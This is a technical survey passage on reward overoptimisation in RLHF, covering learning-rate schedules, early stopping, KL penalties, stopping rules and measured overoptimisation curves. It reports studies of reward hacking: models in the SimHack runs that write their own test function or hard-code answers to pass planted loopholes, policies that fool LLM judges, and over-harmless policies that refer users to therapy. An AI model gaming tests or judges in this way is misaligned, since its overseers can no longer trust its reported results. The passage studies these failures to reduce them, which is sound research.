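### Schedules that arrive and schedules that stop short

Most runs change the learning rate as they go. If update n has learning rate η_n, the same calculation gives

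βk_t = 1 − (1 − η₁β)(1 − η₂β)…(1 − η_tβ).

As long as every η_nβ is below 1, the product goes to zero exactly when the learning rates have an infinite sum, which is one of Robbins and Monro's two conditions for convergence. When the reward is wrong, an infinite sum guarantees that the policy converges to the wrong fixed point. If the sum is finite, the policy stops before reaching that point, so the schedule is a form of early stopping.

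Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have an infinite sum. In the one-feature example without a penalty, they take the policy to its best point in 31 updates and erase all of the gain by update 1,674. If the learning rate instead starts at 0.04 and shrinks by 1% at each update, the rates add up to 4, and the policy settles at its best point even if training continues forever.

A linear or cosine decay to zero moves the policy about half as far as a constant learning rate with the same starting value and number of updates. If the true reward levels off at the end of such a schedule, that is weak evidence that the policy has settled. The policy may have stopped moving only because the steps became tiny, and the true reward could fall under a longer schedule.

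### Steps that are too large

A large learning rate can also ruin training when the reward is exact. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, analyse pass/fail rewards for a single prompt. They take the average of ∇log π over passing responses and subtract its average over failing ones. The component of this difference along the update direction, Δμ, measures how well the update separates passes from failures. If an update moves the parameters by a distance η, the log-odds of passing change by

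ηΔμ, give or take (L + 8G²)η²,

where G limits the length of ∇log π and L limits how fast it changes. Updates of at most half of Δμ/(L + 8G²) are safe, and the pass rate approaches 100% if the values of ηΔμ have an infinite sum. If this sum and the sum of η² are both finite, the log-odds can rise only by a limited amount and the pass rate stays below 100%.

Suk and Duan also construct a problem in which every update points in a good direction, but steps that are too large lower the pass rate each time until it reaches zero. The squared term causes this collapse when it is negative, which happens when failing responses vary more than passing ones along the update direction. They consider this likely for language models because responses can be wrong in so many ways. The proven safe and unsafe step sizes are more than 500 times apart, so the theorems establish how the threshold scales but don't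 determine its value.

Collapse from overshooting lowers the reward used for training, whereas overoptimisation raises it while the true reward falls. A smaller learning rate fixes overshooting but only delays overoptimisation. With a faulty verifier, a safe step size guarantees convergence to a 100% pass rate, but the passing answers can include any wrong ones that the verifier accepts.

The safe step also shrinks as responses get longer and as the pass rate J approaches 1. GRPO accounts for length by dividing by it. But as J approaches 1, GRPO's step shrinks only like √(J(1 − J)), while the safe step shrinks like 1 − J. Relative to the safe step, GRPO's step is about ten times as large at a pass rate of 99% as at 50%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training often stalls below 100%, so a plateau does not necessarily indicate reward error. In their three GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B,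 accuracy rose with the accumulated value of ηΔμ roughly as predicted, but this tests their account of how training progresses, not the threshold for a safe step.

### Where the equivalence breaks

The match between stopping time and KL coefficient depends on using natural policy gradient. The ordinary policy gradient has the same fixed point in the simple examples but takes a different path, because rare responses contribute little to it. An example is the response that π_ref gives once in a million times and the proxy overrates, scoring it 2 points above all the others. Natural policy gradient raises its probability to one half by time 6.9. If the log-odds are the only parameter, the ordinary gradient takes until about time 500,000. Stopping an ordinary run early can therefore keep this response rare, even though it would eventually dominate under a KL penalty of β = 0.1.

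A language model's parameters affect many responses at once, so training on one prompt can speed up changes in its responses to another. Responses also change at different rates for different prompts, so a single stopping time corresponds to a different β for each prompt.

The optimiser changes the path too. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying the proxy reward by ten barely changes the steps. Under the equivalence, it would be like training ten times as long. Momentum keeps the policy moving in old directions for a while after the gradient has changed. Clipping caps the largest updates, so the distance covered is no longer proportional to the gradient.

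*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, with one of two loopholes planted in the tests. One let the model write its own test function, and the other let it pass by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. The step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploited the loophole depended on the learning rate, the number of samples per prompt and the order of the prompts. A model that exploited the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner.

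They then built a simulator that tracks only the log-odds of correct and exploiting programs for each prompt. Each batch of outcomes shifts the log-odds for all prompts by an amount that scales with the learning rate. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the typical halfway step for eight unseen training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%. Using five real runs to estimate the halfway step for five other runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, so a stopping step carried over from earlier runs can be well off even if the recipe stays the same.

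Four prompt orders that Deng and colleagues designed and chose with the simulator delayed the halfway step by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders. Stopping just before that step also gave 4.7% better accuracy without exploits, in relative terms. The product of learning rate and number of updates therefore predicts the damage only when the rest of the training setup stays fixed.

### Stopping with a bound on the reward error

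Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for stopping training safely without knowing exactly how the reward is wrong. The rule needs only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Like Müller and Cayci, they describe a policy by its action frequencies. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space.

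Training first moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, this also raises the true reward. When the path hits a face of the polytope, it turns and continues along the face. Each turn takes it further from the proxy's direction, and the path may eventually point away from the true reward.

Suppose the angle between the rewards is at most θ and the path has turned by an angle φ from the proxy's direction. Every possible true reward still rises as long as φ + θ is below 90°, which means cos φ > sin θ. A developer can measure cos φ by dividing the proxy gain per unit of distance by the largest possible gain per unit of distance. For θ = 30°, the rule is to stop when this ratio falls below one half. If the ratio only falls during training, no other stopping point on the path gives a better worst case for the true reward.

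For a single prompt, the frequencies are the response probabilities. In the example with responses A, B and C, the angle between the two rewards is 133°, so the rule allows no training. If the proxy instead scores C correctly and keeps its small errors on A and B, the angle is 11° and the threshold is 0.19. On the last stretch of the path, probability moves from B to A with a ratio of 0.21, which is above the threshold, so the rule allows training to continue to the right answer.

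Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They used a mixture of a true reward and another random reward as the proxy, and varied the proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This share depends on the worlds and mixtures they chose, so it doesn't estimate how often the same thing happens in language models. They varied the strength of regularisation rather than the training time. For one of their two methods, Müller and Cayci's theorem implies that changing this strength is equivalent to changing when natural policy gradient stops.

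The stopping rule prevented the decline in every case, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the world, and was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. If the assumed limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the policy does as badly as it would without the rule.

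This is difficult to apply to a language model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or the amount of training data. But the angle weights all possible responses equally, including the vast majority that π_ref would almost never produce, so ratings of ordinary samples provide little information about it.

### Stopping without the true reward

Fresh human labels are the most direct signal of when to stop. Raters can, for example, judge whether the current policy's responses are better than those from an earlier checkpoint. Near the peak this takes many labels, because the true reward changes slowly there. In the one-feature example, responses at time 5 would win about 47% of comparisons with responses at time 4, when the true reward peaks. Detecting this difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 2,000 comparisons. By time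 6, about 150 are enough, but a quarter of the gain has been lost.

Comparing two responses from the current policy works better. By the earlier covariance formula, training helps only while better-scored responses really are better. At time 5 in the example, raters would choose the response with the higher proxy reward about 43% of the time, and a little over 400 comparisons would be enough to detect the problem. An agreement rate near 50% may also mean the responses are equally good, but further training would then gain little.

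The labels have to come often enough. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a method for platforms that run many training jobs at once, which stops a job when periodic evaluations show overoptimisation. It reports that in simulated workloads the method saved 24% of the planned computation with an evaluation after every 5% of training, but less than 1% with one after every 30%. Stopping jobs when their training loss levelled off was roughly as accurate as picking jobs at random. Only about 52% of the jobs stopped this way were overoptimising, because the loss levels off at a similar point in healthy runs.

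A second reward model is cheaper than raters but may share the first one's errors. In the one-feature example, another straight-line model fitted to π_ref's responses would have the same slope, so its score would also keep rising forever.

Other signals come from inside the models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop. With Llama2-7B and an ordinary reward model, this gave higher GPT-4-judged win rates than a KL penalty. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compares the policy's internal activations on eight overoptimised responses and eight normal ones, and finds clear differences. The sample is small, and activations for the same text change during training, so a fixed threshold might become unreliable.

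Measuring the length of the policy gradient requires no extra model. In a run by Ackermann and colleagues with a language model judge, the length rose just as the policy began to exploit the judge and true accuracy collapsed. But it can also give no sign of the problem. In the one-feature example without a penalty, the gradient of the proxy reward has the same length before, at and after the peak.

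### Steering towards flat optima

Ackermann and colleagues go further and use the gradient to choose where training ends. They argue for ending at a flat optimum, where small parameter changes barely lower the average proxy reward. They assume that the policy is a normal distribution over continuous actions with a fixed spread, and that the slope of the proxy reward changes gradually. Under these assumptions, the proxy reward at a flat optimum has only a gentle slope around the policy's average action. Two similar actions can have very different proxy rewards only if at least one is far from that average, and the policy rarely takes such actions. If similar actions also have similar true rewards, a flat optimum limits the sharp errors described earlier.

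Language models choose discrete tokens, so the proof does not apply to them directly, and applying its ideas requires defining when two responses are similar. Ackermann and colleagues suggest similarity of meaning, but acknowledge that this is questionable for maths, where a response may deserve a reward only if it gives the one correct answer.

#### Reference resets

One of their methods is to replace π_ref with the current policy at regular intervals, usually every 200 updates. Others had introduced these reference resets to stop the KL penalty from overwhelming the reward. In theory the resets add nothing new. Each stage multiplies the policy by exp(r̂/β), so k complete stages end at

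π_ref · exp(k r̂/β),

the optimum for a single run with coefficient β/k.

The experiments contradict this. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a gold reward model as the true reward. They compared a run with β = 0.3 and five resets to a run with β = 0.06 and no resets. After 1,200 updates, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. The table shows how often each model's summaries beat the reference summaries according to the gold reward model.

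| Model | Before RL | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no constant β matched the resets. Lowering β in steps, so that each stage had the same theoretical optimum, closed only part of the gap.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness. Within each stage, the gradient was large at first and shrank only after the proxy reward had levelled off. The reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell along with the gradient. Longer stages generally gave better results, so stopping each stage as soon as the proxy reward levelled off would have lost much of the benefit.

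Some of the improvement from resets may instead come from a more accurate KL penalty. The experiments used a software library's default, which puts the KL estimate in the loss. Tang and Munos showed that the gradient of this kind of estimate departs from the intended one as the policy moves away from its reference. Resets keep the two policies close, which keeps this difference small.

#### Gradient regularisation

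The more direct method maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty on the squared length of its gradient. Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would take a lot of computation, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it. They calculate the policy gradient, move the parameters a tiny distance along it, calculate the gradient again on the same responses, and use the difference between the two gradients. In their maths runs, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

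The methods were compared on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. All runs used early stopping based on the win rate during training.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Early stopping only | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
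| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The second and third rows show that early stopping is not equivalent to a KL penalty. If both methods passed through the same policies during training, a well-timed stop should have done as well as the penalty, but it was 4 to 9 points worse. Gao and colleagues had found the two methods much more similar.

The advantage of gradient regularisation also depends on the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model with three starting policies and reward models. Gradient regularisation did best in two cases, but with the most accurate reward model, resets scored 42.4% and gradient regularisation 40.2%.

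On the grade-school maths set GSM8K, the benefit was much larger when a 1.5-billion-parameter judge scored the answers than when a program did.

| Method | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL coefficient in these maths runs was a cautious value taken from the earlier experiments, so a tuned penalty might have done better. The gradient regularisation coefficient was not tuned either, though the learning rate used with it was.

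Longer training reduced accuracy on the hardest questions even when a program checked the answers. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, training without regularisation raised accuracy on the hardest group of questions from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 updates, but accuracy then fell to 14.3% by update 1,000. With gradient regularisation, it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues regard the decline as a form of reward hacking in which the policy concentrates on easy questions. But the answer key was correct, so interference between prompts is an equally plausible cause.

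The learning rate may affect systematic error in ways other than through distance. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that gradient descent with finite steps behaves as if it had a small penalty on the squared gradient, and that this penalty grows with the learning rate. In a neural network, a higher learning rate may therefore favour flatter optima, where Ackermann and colleagues expect fewer sharp reward errors. Their best learning rate on AlpacaFarm was 5 × 10⁻⁶ with gradient regularisation and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the other methods, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

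Flatness does not help with the broad error in the one-feature example, because the squared gradient of the proxy reward is the same at every m. The policy still passes its best point at time 4.

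## Do measured training curves match the theory?

The theory predicts that the true reward rises at first, then falls once the reward error grows faster than the real gains. Testing this requires true rewards for many thousands of responses at every stage of optimisation, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Most later measurements build on that experiment.

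### An experiment with a known true reward

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000 or by PPO, usually with no KL penalty.

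With both methods, the average gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The pattern is much less clear for a single prompt. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answers selected by a 12-million-parameter proxy had higher proxy scores as n increased. They were "A sponge" at n = 10 (gold score 0.48), a description of a tornado at n = 100 (−0.34), and a description of a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55).

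### Two curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the average gold reward, measured relative to the starting policy:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(g − h·d),
RL: R(d) = d(g − h·log d).

The coefficient g describes the gain and h describes the harm, and each method has its own values for both. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak.

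| Method | d at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | d where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | g/(2h) | g²/(4h) | g/h |
| RL | exp(g/h − 1) | h · exp(g/h − 1) | exp(g/h) |

The RL curve falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve. At twice the distance at which each curve peaks (four times the KL divergence), best-of-n has lost all its gain, while RL still has 61% of its maximum.

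The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the RL formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the RL formula after trying several others, because it fitted and extrapolated best. The RL formula cannot hold near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Below 1 nat, log d is negative, so the formula implies that a larger h raises the gold reward.

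### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger reward models had a smaller h with both methods, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger d. In RL, a single value of g fitted reward models of every size. Since log 1 = 0, g is the gold reward at d = 1, so the fits imply that reward model size made little difference at 1 nat and mattered only at larger d.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did. Gao and colleagues warn that the shared threshold across model sizes may be an artefact of their setup, because other internal results contradicted it.

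They also suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a more recent experiment on creative writing, gives a reason for caution. Accuracy on familiar data did not by itself predict how well a reward model worked for training a policy, and some intermediate checkpoints worked better than the fully trained versions. Larger reward models again led to better policies, even when the reward model was larger than the policy.

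Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward.

### Which curve does the one-feature example predict?

In the one-feature example from the discussion of covariate shift, the proxy reward is az and the true reward is az − (c/2)z². The true gain at the fixed point is a√(2·KL) − c·KL, which is the same as

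d(a√2 − c·d).

This is the best-of-n formula with g = a√2 and h = c. The example describes the exponential tilt, the ideal result of RL with a KL penalty, and the formulas match because best-of-n comes close to that ideal. For normally distributed scores, choosing the best of 1,000 responses achieves 94% of the highest average proxy gain possible at the same KL divergence.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL divergence without raising either score. This alone would not explain why RL follows a different formula, because wasting a constant share of the KL divergence would stretch the curve along the d axis but keep its best-of-n shape. Either the wasted share changes during training or PPO finds different errors.

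The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of d. RL starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reaches a higher gold peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how far different methods have optimised.

KL divergence can be a misleading guide to overoptimisation even within one method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models with a reward for randomness instead of a KL penalty. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely, while the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters did not immediately collapse.

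The KL values for best-of-n may also be too high, because Gao and colleagues calculated them as log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes is only an upper bound. For example, if the response with the highest proxy reward has a probability of 10% under π_ref, the KL divergence can never exceed 2.3 nats, however large n is.

### How far the policy moves, and what a penalty changes

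In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of updates. The one-feature example predicts this, since its KL divergence after training time t is a²t²/2. Random drift would make the divergence grow only in proportion to the number of updates, so the updates must have moved the policy in a fairly consistent direction. That direction could have been towards better responses, errors in the proxy, or both. With larger KL coefficients the divergence levelled off, which also agrees with the theory.

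Adding a KL penalty made the gold reward settle earlier but did not change the relationship between KL divergence and gold reward. The penalty's effect therefore resembled early stopping, as the equivalence of stopping time and penalty predicts.

The proxy reward did not follow this equivalence. At the same KL divergence, it was higher in runs with a penalty than in runs without one. This could not happen under natural policy gradient, where an unpenalised run has the highest possible proxy reward at each KL divergence. PPO without a penalty evidently fell short of that maximum. The penalty brought it closer, but all the additional proxy reward was error, since the gold reward stayed the same.

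Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, which slows the growth of KL divergence even without an explicit KL penalty (β = 0). Gao and colleagues could not explain why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

### Why independent error cannot explain the fall

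Gao and colleagues call one source of the gap between proxy and gold reward *regressional Goodhart*. Suppose the true reward r* and the error e are independent and normally distributed. The average true reward of responses with proxy reward x is then

E[r* | r̂ = x] = E[r*] + (x − E[r*] − E[e]) · Var(r*)/(Var(r*) + Var(e)).

The formula follows from ordinary linear regression. The slope for predicting r* from r̂ is Cov(r*, r̂)/Var(r̂), and independence makes the covariance equal to Var(r*). Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for non-normal errors that stay within narrow limits.

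The slope is always positive, so the gold reward would have to keep rising with the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues showed this in a simulation where they drew true rewards with a standard deviation of 2 and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, then selected the best of up to 65,536 samples. By the formula, 80% of the proxy gain is real, and the true reward rose steadily with the number of samples.

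Since the measured gold reward falls, some of the error must be of another kind. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to *extremal Goodhart*, in which a relationship that holds in the training data does not hold outside it. For example, longer answers may be better across the range of lengths in the training comparisons but not beyond it. The one-feature example has this kind of error.

They therefore attribute h mainly to extremal errors, and the difference between g and the slope of the proxy reward to regressional errors. The regressional explanation fits the RL results less well. For the exponential tilt with independent normal errors, g would equal √2 times the correlation between proxy and gold reward, in units of the gold reward's standard deviation. So g should be larger for more accurate reward models, but in RL it stayed constant across reward model sizes.

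### Two reward models that drift apart

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied overoptimisation with human comparisons instead of a gold model. They split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against one model and used the other only for testing. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the test model. Larger reward models were more robust.

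The gap between the two models' scores measures only the errors that differ between the two halves of the data. The same kind of raters produced both halves, and Bai and colleagues caution that the models may share failures. The true reward could therefore stop rising before the scores separate.

They also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training. They explain that a small change in the policy alters the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. They infer that most of RLHF stays within this small-change region. However, the proxy reward in the one-feature example is exactly proportional to √KL even at 200 nats, where the true reward has collapsed, so this relationship does not establish that the policy has changed only slightly.

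The KL penalty was too weak to explain these results. With a coefficient of 0.001, a KL divergence of 100 nats reduces the reward by only 0.1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

An average training curve can also hide that a policy is further along in optimisation on some prompts than on others. "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that some early policies were overoptimised for harmlessness while their helpfulness could still improve. These policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything sensitive, such as advising users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. No single stopping time would have suited both the harmlessness and the helpfulness prompts.

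### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains no separate reward model, but it produces similar curves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

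As KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. When β was small, most of the closely tracked runs performed best within the first quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no overoptimisation with IPO. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size had only a weak effect. In DPO the policy also defines the reward, as β · log(π/π_ref), so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

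Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the same form as their best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well. We therefore cannot determine from these data which formula is right, let alone what causes the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a cause that does not involve querying a frozen reward model on unfamiliar responses. Many policies tie for the best fit to the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses. The data compare the first two twice, with each preferred once, and never include the third. DPO's loss then depends only on the ratio of the first two responses' probabilities, so it is equally low for a policy that splits its probability evenly between them and for one that puts almost all its probability on the third and splits the rest evenly. In small simulations, training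 moved substantial probability to responses absent from the data.

### How much optimisation can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. Their model has a fixed set of responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, all with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The data contain M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the policy may move at most K nats from a reference policy that also ignores the rewards. Its gain in true reward is then at most

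σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from the entropy inequality used earlier for KL budgets. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of these are possible answers to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is still μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of Z, the largest amount by which any compared answer's reward exceeds μ, or zero if none does.

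For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(r* − μ)) over the compared answers. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so

E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

Jensen's inequality then gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best choice of t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The bound is close to what a policy can achieve. With M comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and so rank them all. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels give the same result in the limit.

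With p = 0.01, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.3σ, and increasing the budget beyond 2.6 nats does not raise that bound. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 4.2σ and 8.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise increasing the budget K in proportion to log(pM). They say a smaller budget forgoes possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The theorem supports only the first half of this advice. In its construction, the proxy reward is the average true reward given the comparisons, so any policy that relies on those comparisons has the same expected proxy and true reward. In this model, a larger budget eventually stops helping, but it cannot lower the true reward. The true reward can decline only if the proxy has a kind of error that the model excludes. In the one-feature example, the best KL divergence is 8 nats even though the reward model has unlimited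 exact ratings, so letting K grow with log M would eventually take the policy past that optimum.

#### Testing the logarithm

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy, they measured the gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached across values of n. They also reweighted the same responses to approximate the exponential tilt.

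They then fitted a straight line to the peak gold reward against each of √log M, log M, √M and M. The table gives R², the share of variation each fit explains, for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-n.

| Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Noisy, 33.6% changed | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The larger proxies and the exponential tilt gave similar results. The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish about as fast as a logarithm, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. The difference between √log M and log M was not statistically significant for the smallest proxy, but with noiseless labels, the results for the two larger proxies favoured √log M.

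The fit held even though the gold scores were not exactly normal. It also held from 600 comparisons upwards, with little sign of the threshold that Gao and colleagues saw near 2,000. But the fit is to the height of the peak, while the advice about K concerns the KL divergence at which the peak occurs. The experiment included no policy training or human raters, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

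### Curves without a late decline

An imperfect proxy does not always produce a peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation increases under best-of-n and related methods: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. The paper states as a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point.

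The theorem needs a further assumption, for example that the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for all others. The average true reward under best-of-n is then 0.40 at n = 1, 0.60 at n = 3, 0.01 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 10,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would miss the second rise, to above 0.99 by n = 50,000.

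Khalaf and colleagues also changed the shape of the curve by reversing the relationship between proxy and true reward for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50 samples, choosing less strictly by score gave a true reward 10% higher than best-of-n. With 50 samples, the highest-scoring one falls in the faulty 5% about 92% of the time.

Some recent curves barely fall. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that performance kept improving with n for every version of its reward model, except the 1.7-billion-parameter version on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *ViCo* (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces charts, using a reward that checks the chart's structure, and ran for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length. The training reward and GPT-4o's independent score rose together, and GPT-4o's score slipped only from 3.6 to 3.5 after step 1,500.

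These curves may reflect accurate rewards, or they may end too early to show a decline. In the one-feature example, a run that stops before the peak looks the same as a run with a harmless reward error.

### Recent declines, and gold scores that may be wrong

Human evaluators have also observed the decline. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), they found that ordinary PPO had improved the model after 79 steps but made it much worse by step 158, even though the proxy reward rose throughout. Two measurements cannot determine the shape of the curve, but they show that the decline is not just an artefact of gold reward models.

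The decline in the *Rubric Dropout* experiments appeared in policies of three sizes. The table gives their gold scores on questions outside the training set, graded by a stronger judge than the one used in training.

| Policy size | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
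| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The drop from the peak has no consistent trend with policy size, which agrees with Gao and colleagues. Another result fits the theory less well. The researchers removed a random part of each rubric at every step, removing the same part for all responses to a prompt. Before GRPO's normalisation, this changes the average update only by a constant factor, so it should add noise without changing where training leads. Yet dropping about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, with similar reward on the training task. The normalisation may partly explain this, because it divides by a different standard deviation for each selection of criteria.

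A better judge reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a judge that agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. The weaker judge's scores diverged more clearly from the panel's during training, but the stronger judge still credited some criteria that the panel rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that under a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%, with no such trend under a strong judge.

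All these comparisons depend on the gold score. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a gold judge with a constant bias would shift the whole curve but could not make it fall while the proxy rises. This holds for a constant bias, but the gold judge's errors could also change as the policy changes. Errors that the gold judge shares with the proxy would make the decline look smaller than it is. Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold models were both based on GPT-3, so errors common to both would not appear in their curves at all. Gupta and Joshi report such a failure, in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to produce outputs that also fooled the gold judge, with a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

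## What happens when the reward model is retrained on the policy's own outputs?

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and then continue training the policy. Bai and colleagues were already doing this in 2022.

When the reward model is retrained on the policy's responses, its error comes to depend on the policy, so the objective changes from round to round. Training can converge only to a policy that is optimal for the reward model and a reward model that best fits that policy's responses.

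### A pair that reproduces itself

In the one-feature example, the true reward is z − z²/8, the reward model is a straight line, and the policy's average z is m. The best slope for the policy's responses is 1 − m/4, and the optimal policy for a slope s has m = s/β. Both hold at once only if

m = 1/(β + 1/4).

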